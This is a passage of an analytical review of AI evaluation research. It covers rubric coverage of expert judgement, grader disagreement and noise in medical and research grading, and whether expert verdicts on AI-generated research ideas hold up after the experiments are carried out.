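Ten scientists, nearly all of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, set the criteria for *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether AI agents can do scientific research. For each of 15 papers, one of its authors proposed an unpublished follow-up and said what a successful attempt would have to achieve. A language model turned these conditions into detailed rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to the rubrics and task descriptions. Nine agents then each wrote a follow-up to every paper, and none of the 135 attempts met all the conditions.

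To test the rubrics, Lee and colleagues had the scientists read three of the follow-ups to their own papers without knowing which agent wrote each. The scientists said whether each attempt had achieved its stated goal, what major weaknesses they would raise as reviewers, and whether it came close to the original paper in quality or impact. The team split the answers into separate points and checked whether any rubric item covered each point and, if so, whether the automated grader had reached the same verdict.

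| Question to the scientist | Points made | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and same verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did it achieve the stated goal? | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Is it near the original in quality or impact? | 73 | 55 | 35 |

(The counts in the last two columns are conversions from the paper's percentages.)

The match on the stated goal is impressive because the scientists had settled the rubrics before they saw any of the attempts. But it mostly shows that the rubric results and the scientists' judgements agree about failure. No attempt fully succeeded, so the comparison couldn't test whether they would also agree about success.

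The grader agreed with the scientists on about 69% of the points about quality that a rubric item covered, when Lee and colleagues averaged over papers (confidence interval 54% to 83%). The scientists made 73 points about quality, including those that no item covered, and the rubrics reproduced 35 of them, just under half.

The misses were of two kinds. One scientist complained that the papers "do not tell a story", and no rubric item dealt with storytelling. Another complained that a paper summarised earlier work without showing how that work had motivated its own method. Two items covered this concern, but the grader passed the paper on both, citing its many comparisons with earlier methods. The scientist never denied that the paper made these comparisons, but the comparisons didn't explain why the new method took the form it did.

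Lee and colleagues conclude that judgements of this kind should stay with experts. That is sensible for now, but the complaint about earlier work is a clear written criterion, which the scientist stated that precisely only after reading the paper. The five readers who caught AI-written articles also noticed some of their clues only while reading an article. Experts may therefore be able to put most of their objections to each paper into words and still be unable to write a list that anticipates their objections to the next one. Lee and colleagues suggest adding the scientists' new criticisms to the rubrics. If they do, it would be useful to measure how many of the criticisms of the next batch the longer rubrics cover.

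### Learning from what experts do

Polanyi's remark that we know more than we can tell is about the person who has the knowledge, and someone who watches that person work might be able to tell more. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tried this with mathematics tutoring. They used real online conversations that end with a child's mistake, each followed by a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert teacher would have given.

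Earlier researchers interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide to responding to mistakes. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o 320 of the conversations, with both replies, and asked it to write a guide to how the experts think. They also had it write another without seeing any conversations. Then they recruited people who had never tutored mathematics, gave most of them one of the guides, and had each person reply to five new mistakes. A language model scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The gap below is the experts' average score minus the novices'.

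| Guide that the novices received | Gap to the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by a model that saw no conversations | 0.48 |
| Drawn from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Drawn by a model from experts' replies | −0.09 |

The guide that the model drew from the experts' replies did significantly better than each of the others. It also did better than the interview guide when GPT-4o, rather than a person, wrote the replies. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, could neither produce a useful guide of this kind nor benefit from one.

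The model's guide had its clearest advantage over the interview guide in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant in either experiment. In the model's guide, the tutor begins by acknowledging the student's effort, while in the interview guide, encouraging the student is one of ten possible strategies. The experts had therefore mentioned encouragement but given it less prominence than it had in their own replies. In Collins's terms, this is relational knowledge, and an interviewer who had the replies at hand could have drawn it out.

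There are also reasons to doubt that the scores measure expertise. GPT-4o's replies, written with the guide based on expert behaviour, scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own. Replies written with a college web page of general tips on correcting students scored about as well overall as those written with the guide, though lower for usefulness. Eight experienced tutors rated a sample of replies and broadly agreed with the model's scores (a rank correlation of 0.71), but nobody measured whether children learned more. The study does show that interviews can understate how much can be written down, so an expert's silence about a skill doesn't prove that it can't be put into words.

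### Who writes the criteria and who applies them

If criteria can come from someone other than the expert, developers will naturally ask a language model to write them. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on 1,147 pairs of answers. It favoured difficult pairs, including some in which the worse answer is longer, better formatted or more confident. Annotators wrote a short list of yes/no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Model judges then judged which answer was better with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, or with the annotators' rubric.

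| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 47% | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39% | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-5.1 | 52% | 55% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57% | 60% | 83% |

One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year". Under the human rubric, a good answer would notice that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it favoured an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total. Generating more criteria did not help, but increasing the number of human criteria from two to eight raised one judge's accuracy from 75% to 85%. The best automatic method recovered only 54% of the human-written criteria.

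This result is relevant to the gaps Spangher and colleagues found, because they also relied heavily on models to propose criteria. However, their search also used data on which texts people had preferred to keep the criteria that predicted those choices, while the models in *RubricBench* were given only the request. The comparison still suggests that rubrics written by good human authors might close part of the gap, but Spangher and colleagues did not test this.

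Even with the human rubrics, the judges got about one pair in six wrong. Sometimes both answers met every criterion. At other times the judge noticed that an answer failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation, so writing a criterion down does not ensure that a grader will weight it as its author intended.

A rubric may also work because of the official answer it includes rather than its criteria. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) had models answer open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations and grade one another's answers, then removed parts of the rubric for 12 of the questions. The intraclass correlation between the judges was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 without the criteria and scoring levels but with the official answer, where one existed. When Lin removed the official answer too, the correlation fell to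 0.628 and the scores rose.

The loss varied by question. The judges separated good and bad answers as well as before on a mathematics question they could solve themselves, but on questions they could check only against the official answer, the spread between the answers shrank to about a third of its former size. In these examinations, the expert's main written contribution was therefore the solution, and the advice on how to judge answers added little.

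Examination boards publish no official answer for essays. The judges scored the six models' essays within 0.04 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1, whether they had a rubric with 26 levels or no guidance at all. No person marked the essays, so Lin can't tell whether the criteria failed to separate them or they were equally good. A legal memo or a care plan is more like an essay than like a question with an official answer, so it is risky to expect grading there to be as reliable as it is for such questions.

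All these graders were models. On the second view, *people* outside a field can check a verdict. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, includes a small test of this. It compares ways of building autograders on four tasks with existing expert scores. For two of the tasks, non-experts also graded answers using the experts' rubric. Three administrative assistants graded 47 school essays, and three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded 48 answers to specialised biology questions.

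An autograder given the whole rubric in a single prompt came as close to the experts' scores as the non-experts did, and in some cases closer, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Dev and colleagues reasonably recommend autograders as a substitute for non-expert graders. But with three people per task, the comparison can't show how well a typical layperson grades. An autograder that beats a layperson on biology may also be using knowledge from its training that isn't in the rubric and that the layperson can't check.

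The RAND team also tried splitting the rubric into a tree of smaller, weighted criteria, which consistently did worse than the single prompt. In Metwally and McDuff's study, by contrast, smaller questions had made graders of health answers more consistent. The tree may have done worse because the original rubrics described whole levels of performance. A description such as "a well-organised essay with minor lapses" loses some of its meaning when a grader scores the organisation and the lapses separately, because the rubric's writer never said how many lapses good organisation makes up for.

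### What would settle the question for a field

None of these studies compares all the relevant groups of graders. To find out how much of the judgement of legal memos, for example, fits into written criteria, an evaluator could ask experienced lawyers to write the best rubric they can and then grade a batch of memos. One group of laypeople would grade the same memos with the rubric. A second group would grade them without it, after studying a few hundred memos that the lawyers had already graded. After each batch, the lawyers would revise the rubric to address the first group's errors and any faults they had found in the memos that no item covered. Lawyers who had not helped write the rubric would grade the next batch, which would contain new memos, preferably by a new model.

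Suppose two lawyers agree on 85% of new memos. If the rubric group starts by agreeing with a lawyer on 65% and rises to 84% after a few revisions, the second view is right about legal memos, and the lawyers' verdicts fit into criteria even if writing them took several attempts. The share of new faults that the rubric already covers should also rise. If it stays around three quarters, the figure for scientific quality in *Into the Unknown*, the lawyers are adding items for memos they have already seen without capturing what they will object to in the next one.

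If the rubric group levels off at 70% while the group that studied examples reaches 84%, people can learn something from graded memos that the lawyers could not write down, which would favour the first view. Before concluding that nobody can write it down, the evaluator should give the same examples to a language model and ask it to write the criteria, as Cho and colleagues did.

Both groups might also stop improving at 70%. The lawyers might have a skill that takes years to acquire, or they might share professional habits that have nothing to do with the quality of a memo. The evaluator couldn't tell which from the lawyers' agreement with one another. The chick experiment didn't have this problem because each chick in the pictures was in fact male or female. For legal work, the evaluator would need items with known answers, such as memos whose main argument a court had rejected.

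## Why expert graders disagree: error, missing information or different standards

In the imagined test of legal memos, two lawyers agreed on 85% of the new ones. How an evaluator should handle the other 15% depends on why the lawyers disagreed. One of them may have skimmed a page and missed a deadline. Both may have read carefully but guessed differently about what the client wanted, because that wasn't in the file. Or they may have different standards, with one expecting a memo to mention every risk and the other only the serious ones.

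### What to do with a split verdict

Evaluators usually treat disagreement as error, so they average the scores or take a majority vote. This makes sense if all the graders are trying to measure the same thing and their errors partly cancel. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) describes averaging as the standard response to disagreement among developers who train models on human judgements. It adds that papers on such training rarely report how well the graders agreed.

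If graders disagree because they lack information, the remedy is to supply it. Given only the message "my chest feels tight", one doctor may picture a student who has just been running and another a 60-year-old smoker. They could then give opposite verdicts on the same reply, each correct for the patient they have in mind. Averaging those verdicts would produce a grade that is wrong for both patients.

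Other researchers think evaluators should keep and report disagreement. Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty challenged the assumption that every item has one true label. According to Borgohain and Mariathas's summary of this argument, people who label data may disagree because the content is ambiguous, the guidelines are vague or the people themselves differ. Valerio Basile and colleagues want evaluations to model disagreement rather than force a consensus. Federico Cabitza and colleagues would keep each person's label in the data, since replacing them with a single agreed label loses information.

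Most research on why graders disagree has studied ordinary people labelling text, for example as toxic or harmless. Professionals might disagree less, because training should correct their mistakes and teach them a common standard, but it can also give them more sophisticated reasons to disagree.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The 2021 book *Noise*, by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, distinguishes three kinds of variation in judgment. *Level noise* is variation in how strict graders are overall. *Pattern noise* is variation in how graders respond to particular cases, even if they are equally strict overall. *Occasion noise* is variation in one person's verdicts on the same case at different times.

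| Kind of noise | Grader A | Grader B | When both grade again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 7, 5, 8 | 5, 3, 6 | Same scores |
| Pattern | 7, 5, 8 | 8, 7, 5 | Same scores |
| Occasion | 7, 5, 8 | 8, 7, 5 | Different scores |

In the first row, B scores every answer two points lower than A does. In the second, the graders' averages are equal, but B scores the second answer higher than A does and the third lower, perhaps because B dislikes the third answer's blunt tone. The third row starts with the same scores as the second, so the graders had to score the answers again before anyone could tell pattern noise from occasion noise. The intraclass correlation has the same limitation when each grader scores each answer once, because its error term combines the two.

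These kinds of noise don't match the three explanations neatly. Occasion noise is error, since the grader contradicts an earlier verdict on the same answer. A stable difference between graders, however, may come from different standards or from a stable mistake. If a third pharmacist had read the later trials, her grades would have differed consistently from those of the two who relied on the old handbook. All three could have explained their grades in an interview, even though the two who used the handbook were wrong about the dose.

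### Three psychiatrists

Jafari and colleagues examined whether different standards could explain very unreliable scores from three psychiatrists. The psychiatrists graded 360 answers by GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about problems such as suicidal thoughts, delusions and ADHD. They spent 90 minutes together reviewing the scales and comparing practice scores, then graded separately without knowing which model had written each answer. They scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight factors, using written descriptions of what each score meant.

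| Factor | Reliability of one psychiatrist (ICC) | Reliability of the average of three |
|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 |

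By Cicchetti's thresholds, every figure for a single psychiatrist is poor. Disagreement was also larger on some of the most dangerous topics. Scores differed from each answer's mean by an average of 0.60 points on answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.46 on answers about ADHD. The difference is small on a five-point scale but unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.022).

The disagreement is clearest on the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly an answer states the limits of what a chatbot can do. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 answers (92%) a score of 2. Psychiatrist A gave 170 answers a 4, and C gave 163 of those a 2. In interviews after the grading, C explained that an answer earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the answer suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

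Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was −0.203, which Jafari and colleagues call structured disagreement worse than chance. A difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha even if the psychiatrists did not rank the answers in opposite orders. If one grader always gave 4 and another always gave 2, they would differ on every answer, while two scores drawn at random from the pool would differ only about half the time. Alpha would then be about −1. Much of the disagreement about boundaries is therefore level noise, which C's explanation accounts for well.

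The interviews also revealed broader differences. A first asked whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether the person would go on to seek help, because someone who gets a cold reply may close the chat and not try again. C stressed that an answer may suit one culture and be completely wrong for another. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the three were applying coherent but incompatible clinical philosophies, and that better measurement would not remove the disagreement.

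### What an average of 4 and 2 means

When expert A scores an answer 4 for boundaries and expert C scores it 2, the average is 3, which neither would defend. Suppose one answer suggests seeing a therapist but doesn't say it comes from an AI, while another says it comes from an AI but doesn't suggest a therapist. A might score them 4 and 2, and C might score them 2 and 4. Both answers average 3, so a developer who saw only the averages would think they were equally mediocre. With the separate scores, the developer could see that an answer that did both would probably please everyone.

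The average also depends on which graders are recruited. A panel with two graders like A and one like C would give the first answer an average of 3.3 and the second 2.7. With two graders like C and one like A, the second answer would score higher. Jafari and colleagues therefore describe averaging as a policy choice. They suggest that graders state their clinical approach before they start, so that evaluators can publish scores for each approach. A hospital that requires chatbots to identify themselves could then look at scores from graders who share that requirement.

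This seems like good advice, but the scores for boundaries don't show that the disagreement can't be resolved. The psychiatrists used two different tests to answer the same rubric question. An evaluator could replace the scale with two yes/no criteria, "Says that it is an AI and not a professional" and "Suggests professional help", and A and C would presumably agree on both. They might still disagree about how many points each criterion deserves, but a hospital or regulator could settle that openly.

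A rating is *indeterminate* when the rubric allows more than one correct score. Two graders who both think either 2 or 4 would be fair may appear to disagree because the form allows only one answer. An evaluator could check for this by asking graders to mark every score the rubric could reasonably support, as well as the one they prefer. If both graders mark 2 and 4, the rubric needs rewriting. If each rejects the other's score, they really disagree.

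The evidence for three coherent philosophies is also thin. Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different specialties and outlooks, but included only one of each, so they can't tell whether C's scores reflect a school of thought or one person's habits. A larger study could recruit several psychiatrists with each outlook and check whether those who share one score similarly. The team calls the result an existence proof and wants others to repeat it with more panels.

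C's supposed coherence is also a problem. C gave the lowest scores for quality but the highest for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78), which the paper takes to mean that C saw the most harm. However, the paper also says that 5 is the best score on every factor. A psychiatrist is unlikely to rate typical answers from these models as close to the maximum possible harm. If a high score means little harm, C found the answers less helpful but also less dangerous than the other graders did. That is a reasonable view, but it is not the one the paper attributes to C.

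### 186 physicians

B also gave a reason for disagreement unrelated to standards. Graders have to imagine who is receiving an answer, and B said: "I might imagine a different person than you do." Borgohain and Mariathas tested the effect of missing information on a much larger scale, using verdicts from 186 of HealthBench's physicians. Their data cover 29,511 cases, in each of which physicians judged whether one answer met one criterion. Exactly two physicians gave a verdict in 94.1% of cases, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of all cases.

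The physician doing the grading accounted for 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and the criterion being applied accounted for 15.8%, because answers meet some criteria more often than others. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%. Seven physicians had unusual pass rates, but removing their verdicts lowered the rate of disagreement by only 0.06 percentage points.

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the 81.8% remainder as pattern noise and occasion noise, but it must also include differences between cases, because their model has no term for the individual case. If one answer clearly meets a criterion and another clearly fails it, that difference ends up in the remainder. Two physicians disagree on 22.5% of cases, so the variance between verdicts on the same case is half of 0.225, or about 0.11, compared with a total variance of 0.18. Disagreement therefore makes up a little over 60% of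 the total variance, and nearly all of it is pattern and occasion noise. Just over 20% of the total comes from differences between answers that the physicians tended to agree about.

Disagreement among the physicians was very hard to predict. The specialty of the question made little difference, and a model based on simple features, such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion, had an AUC of only 0.58 (0.5 is chance). A model that used numerical representations of the whole text did no better than chance.

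The most useful clue to the disagreement was whether the conversation lacked information. Other physicians had labelled some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

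Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement between doctors by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Doctors who all know that the evidence is unsettled can agree that a good answer should say so. But if they don't know whether the patient is 20 or 60, they may be judging different situations.

Borgohain and Mariathas stress that missing or ambiguous information explains only about 3.4% of the variation in disagreement. Its effect looks larger in a simple count. If physicians had disagreed on conversations with missing or ambiguous information only as often as on those with no uncertainty, the table would have shown about 31% fewer disagreements in total.

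That estimate assumes the missing information caused the disagreement, which is uncertain. Conversations with missing context may also have had criteria that are harder to apply, such as whether the chatbot asked the right follow-up questions. Physicians disagreed on 30.0% of cases with criteria about seeking context, the highest rate for any group of criteria, compared with 19.2% for criteria about expressing uncertainty. An experiment could settle this by giving half the physicians the missing details about the patient while keeping the answers and criteria the same.

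Evaluators should keep vague messages in their tests, because real users send them and a good chatbot has to handle them. They could tell all the graders to judge the answer as a reply to anyone who might plausibly have sent the message, so that the graders are at least trying to answer the same question.

### Why the two studies point in different directions

Jafari and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the graders' different approaches, while Borgohain and Mariathas found that it mattered little which physician was grading. These findings differ partly because of who did the grading. One unusual grader has a large effect on the results in a panel of three, especially if the researchers chose the graders for their differences, but very little effect among 186.

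Graders also have less room to differ in strictness on a narrow yes/no criterion than on a five-point scale. Two doctors might give the reply to the man with the tight chest a 3 and a 4 for urgency but agree that it tells him to call an ambulance.

The figure of 2.4% also measures only general strictness. A physician who was harsh about disclaimers and generous about harm, as C may have been, could look average overall. When Borgohain and Mariathas let each physician's strictness vary by criterion, about half of the 15.8% of variance they had attributed to the criteria shifted to these individual differences. Personal standards about particular criteria may therefore account for roughly 8% of the variance, more than three times as much as general strictness but far less than the noise in individual cases.

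### Grading the same answer twice

Nobody in either study graded the same answer twice, so neither study can separate pattern noise from occasion noise. The difference matters because a physician who would give the opposite verdict next month isn't expressing a standard. Occasion noise could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined breast biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer) and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time. On that basis, Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20% to 40% of their unexplained remainder, but they have no data to check this.

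X-ray readers in the 1940s who read the same films twice disagreed with one another in about 30% of cases and with themselves in about 20%. For yes/no verdicts, dividing the second figure by the first gives the share of disagreement between readers that comes from each reader's own inconsistency, here about two thirds. Different standards could therefore explain at most a third of the disagreement.

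The Cochran–Weiss–Shanteau ratio requires graders to score the same answers more than once, and an evaluator of AI answers could run the same check on those repeated scores. Graders who remembered an answer might repeat their earlier verdict to be consistent, which would make occasion noise look smaller than it is.

If a disagreement is stable, the graders can discuss it. A grader who has misread a sentence will usually change their verdict when a colleague points to it, but one with a different standard may read the sentence again and not change theirs.

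### What researchers found when they compared notes

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recorded ten AI safety researchers discussing their disagreements over how to score research proposals. The study was meant to produce a test of whether AI models can judge such proposals, as part of Anthropic's work on automating safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5 in about six minutes and said how confident they were. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, for about four minutes per proposal, and revised their scores.

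A language model sorted the reasons for disagreement that came up in the transcripts.

| Reason for disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| The researchers expected different results, for example from a technique | 23% |
| They gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% |
| One had misread the proposal | 17% |
| One did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
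| It was unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

Mistakes, missing information and different standards all appear in the table, but none accounts for most of the disagreements. A misreading or a gap in one researcher's knowledge accounts for 26%, and confusing or ambiguous material for 11%. Different weights, the clearest case of different standards, account for 21%. The most common reason is that researchers expect different results, which doesn't fit any of the three explanations well. These researchers disagree about a fact that nobody knows yet, and they would need an experiment to settle it.

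Discussion can clear up misreadings, so we might expect it to have raised agreement. To check, Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion. Agreement by chance would be 50%.

| | Weak confidence | Medium confidence | Strong confidence | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 56% | 49% | 59% | 53% |
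| After discussion | 46% | 42% | 68% | 49% |

Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised agreement from 53% to 68%, but discussion alone did not help, as the last column shows. The 68% comes from the 65 of 353 comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident after talking to a colleague. Even among confident researchers, the rise from 59% to 68% could easily be chance because the samples are so small.

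One possible reason is that discussion led each pair to a different shared view. Jafari and colleagues similarly warn that long discussions before grading may make experts conform rather than judge better. The TASTE team guarded against mistaking conformity for accuracy by comparing researchers with people outside their own discussion. If the team had measured agreement only within pairs, discussion might have looked much more successful.

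### What selection does to the claim

For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs, and they treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer. The team estimated that other researchers' scores matched this answer 77% of the time. The match rate was 83% on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

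Choosing clear cases can raise agreement without improving anyone's judgement. Suppose one pair in ten is clear, and researchers agree on 80% of the clear pairs and toss coins on the rest. They will agree on 53% of all pairs, but on 80% of those in a benchmark that keeps only the clear ones. The team selected pairs by one researcher's confidence and scores, not by whether others agreed. But it chose these filters partly because they raised agreement in the same data, so the 77% figure may be somewhat too high.

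Selecting clear cases is reasonable for testing whether a model can detect large differences in quality, but it limits what the results can show. The 135 proposals could form 9,045 pairs, and the benchmark keeps about 1% of them. Someone using a model to choose between proposals will mostly face closer choices. On those, the researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance, so there is no sound answer key for testing a model. Results would be easier to interpret if every benchmark that selects clear cases also reported agreement before the selection, as this one does.

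### What a model's low score means

Baig and colleagues report that the best model in the August 2026 results, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of the pairs, and the worst matched them on about 41%. With only 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so none of the other models did clearly better or worse than chance, and even Fable 5 was barely above it.

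The models may simply be poor judges of research, and some of their behaviour supports this. When Baig and colleagues swapped the order of the two proposals, the probability that a model gave to its preferred proposal changed by up to 25 percentage points. This is the model equivalent of occasion noise, and models with more of it tended to score lower.

Errors in the labels can't explain much of the gap between the researchers and Fable 5. If researchers' errors are independent, 77% agreement means that each is right about 87% of the time. A flawless judge would then match the labels about 87% of the time, and Fable 5's 60% would mean it is right about 64% of the time. The comparison does favor the researchers in one way, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague while the models worked alone.

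But some of the failures look more like the result of a different standard. Baig and colleagues report that Fable 5 matched the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it matched them on only about four of the other 18 pairs, in which both proposals answered the same question. Random guessing would do that badly only about once in 65 attempts. On these 18 pairs, models often preferred the proposal that answered the question better, although under the rubric graders were not supposed to focus on this. When the team hid the question, models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

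A funder who had asked a specific question might want the proposal that answers it, so the models' preference makes some sense. It is still a failure on this test, because the models had the rubric and did not follow it. Most models did score higher with the rubric than without it, and Fable 5 rose from 46% to 60%. This suggests that the benchmark partly measures how well a model picks up one group's idea of a good proposal.

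The ten researchers all came from two organisations, a fellowship programme called MATS and a research centre called Constellation, and Baig and colleagues acknowledge that the group's views may not represent the field. The researchers who checked the labels were from the same group, so a preference shared by all ten would not have lowered the agreement rate of 77%.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) avoids this problem by scoring research taste on the results of experiments. A model designs experiments one after another on a fixed problem, and a separate coding agent runs them. The score depends on how much compute the model needs to match a human expert. The experts' best attempts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Opus 5.5 (confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The earlier Opus 5 had scored near chance on TASTE.

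The two benchmarks tested different models on different skills, and TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, which matters a great deal in judging a proposal. So models may be good at designing experiments and bad at choosing what to study, or they may be better at choosing than the TASTE labels suggest. An inexpensive follow-up would be to have safety researchers from elsewhere, such as universities, grade the same 92 pairs. If they matched the labels about 77% of the time, one group's tastes would probably not explain the models' low scores. If they matched them around 60% of the time, Fable 5 would be doing about as well as a qualified outsider.

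## Whether experts' verdicts hold up against later results

Researchers from elsewhere could show whether the TASTE labels reflect one group's taste, but finding out whether that taste identifies good research would require carrying out the proposals. A later result can test a whole panel's verdicts, including for errors its members share, so it would be useful evidence under all four views. Whether such a result is available depends on the field.

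| When a result arrives | A grader's verdict | What could test it |
|---|---|---|
| Soon | This code will crash when two customers book the same seat | Running it |
| When someone does the work | This research idea will beat existing methods | Carrying it out |
| When someone does the work | This proof is valid | Writing it so that a computer can check each step |
| Late | This paper will change its field | What other researchers do over many years |
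| Never | This is a strong objection to utilitarianism | Only further argument |

Even when results arrive, people usually see them only for the verdicts they acted on. Suppose reviewers fund 20 of 100 proposals and 12 of the 20 succeed. If 48 of the 80 rejected proposals would also have succeeded, the success rate is 60% in both groups, and the reviewers did no better than choosing at random. They usually can't make this comparison because rejected proposals are not carried out.

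### Research ideas before and after the experiments

Two linked studies avoided this problem by randomly choosing which ideas to carry out. In the first, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), 49 researchers each wrote up an idea for a new way of prompting language models, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Then 79 researchers reviewed the ideas without knowing which were AI-generated, spending about half an hour on each review. On a 1-to-10 scale, they rated the AI ideas 5.64 for novelty on average and the human ideas 4.84. The average overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas, were too close to separate.

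The reviewers hardly agreed with one another. The team randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarter of the ideas, and checked whether the other half also placed those ideas high or low. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. By the same measure, reviewers who read finished papers with results agreed more often, at 66.0% in an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024, another leading AI conference.

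In the second study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited researchers to carry out 24 of the AI ideas and 19 of the human ones. Each researcher chose some topics and received an idea from them at random. They could change details such as the dataset but not the method, and they spent 103 hours on average before writing a four-page paper. Then 58 reviewers scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

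| Average score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the experiments, reviewers rated the AI ideas significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After the experiments, scores for the AI ideas dropped significantly more than those for the human ideas on every measure, and the AI ideas no longer led. It is less certain that the human ideas were better, because with only 43 projects the remaining difference could be due to chance.

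The first panel had therefore overrated the AI ideas as a group, and adding more reviewers of the same kind would not have corrected this. They may have done so because, judging by their comments before the experiments, many assumed that the method would work, asked how interesting it would be if it did, and seldom discussed the design of the experiments. One AI idea excited a reviewer because native speakers of several languages would judge the outputs, but the researcher who carried it out replaced them with a language model to save time and money. Human judges were replaced in six of the AI ideas and none of the human ones, though leaving out those six did not change the conclusions. Another AI idea called for a dataset that did not exist.

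The first panel was also poor at predicting which ideas *within* each group would do well. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the experiments was −0.09 for the AI ideas and 0.16 for the human ones. With so few ideas, these figures are very imprecise (the 95% intervals are about −0.48 to 0.32 and −0.32 to 0.57), so the reviewers may have had moderate skill. Noise in the scores also lowers the correlation. If the average scores had a reliability of 0.3 before the experiments and 0.6 after, even a perfect relationship between the underlying judgements would appear as a correlation of only about 0.42 (the square root of 0.3 × 0.6).

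The outcome in Si and colleagues' study is another panel's verdict. The AI ideas lost almost two points on effectiveness, the score closest to a factual measure, because the second panel could see whether a method had beaten competing methods in the experiments. But one person carried out each idea, and a better programmer might have got a better result. The ideas were also all about prompting, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about the ideas of current models.

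Replacing such reviewers with a model could let through many unsound proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,099 research proposals extracted from ICLR submissions, with the results removed. On average, the models approved 74% of the proposals whose full papers the conference's reviewers had judged unsound. Because the reviewers had seen the results and the models had not, 12 researchers also judged 327 of the proposals from the same text as the models. The models approved 65% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound. A stricter prompt cut the 74% approval rate to 20%, but the models then recognised only 36% of the sound proposals.

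### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematicians can often settle whether a proof is correct by writing it in a language such as Lean, in which a small program checks that every step follows from earlier steps or accepted axioms. Without such a program, whether a proof is accepted depends on expert readers, who can be quick and right. In 2018 the mathematician Michael Atiyah announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and released a five-page summary. 444's *Egy nagy túrót bizonyított a 89 éves lovag, nem a Riemann-sejtést* (2018) reports that readers rejected the proof within days because it relied on a function with properties that no function can have.

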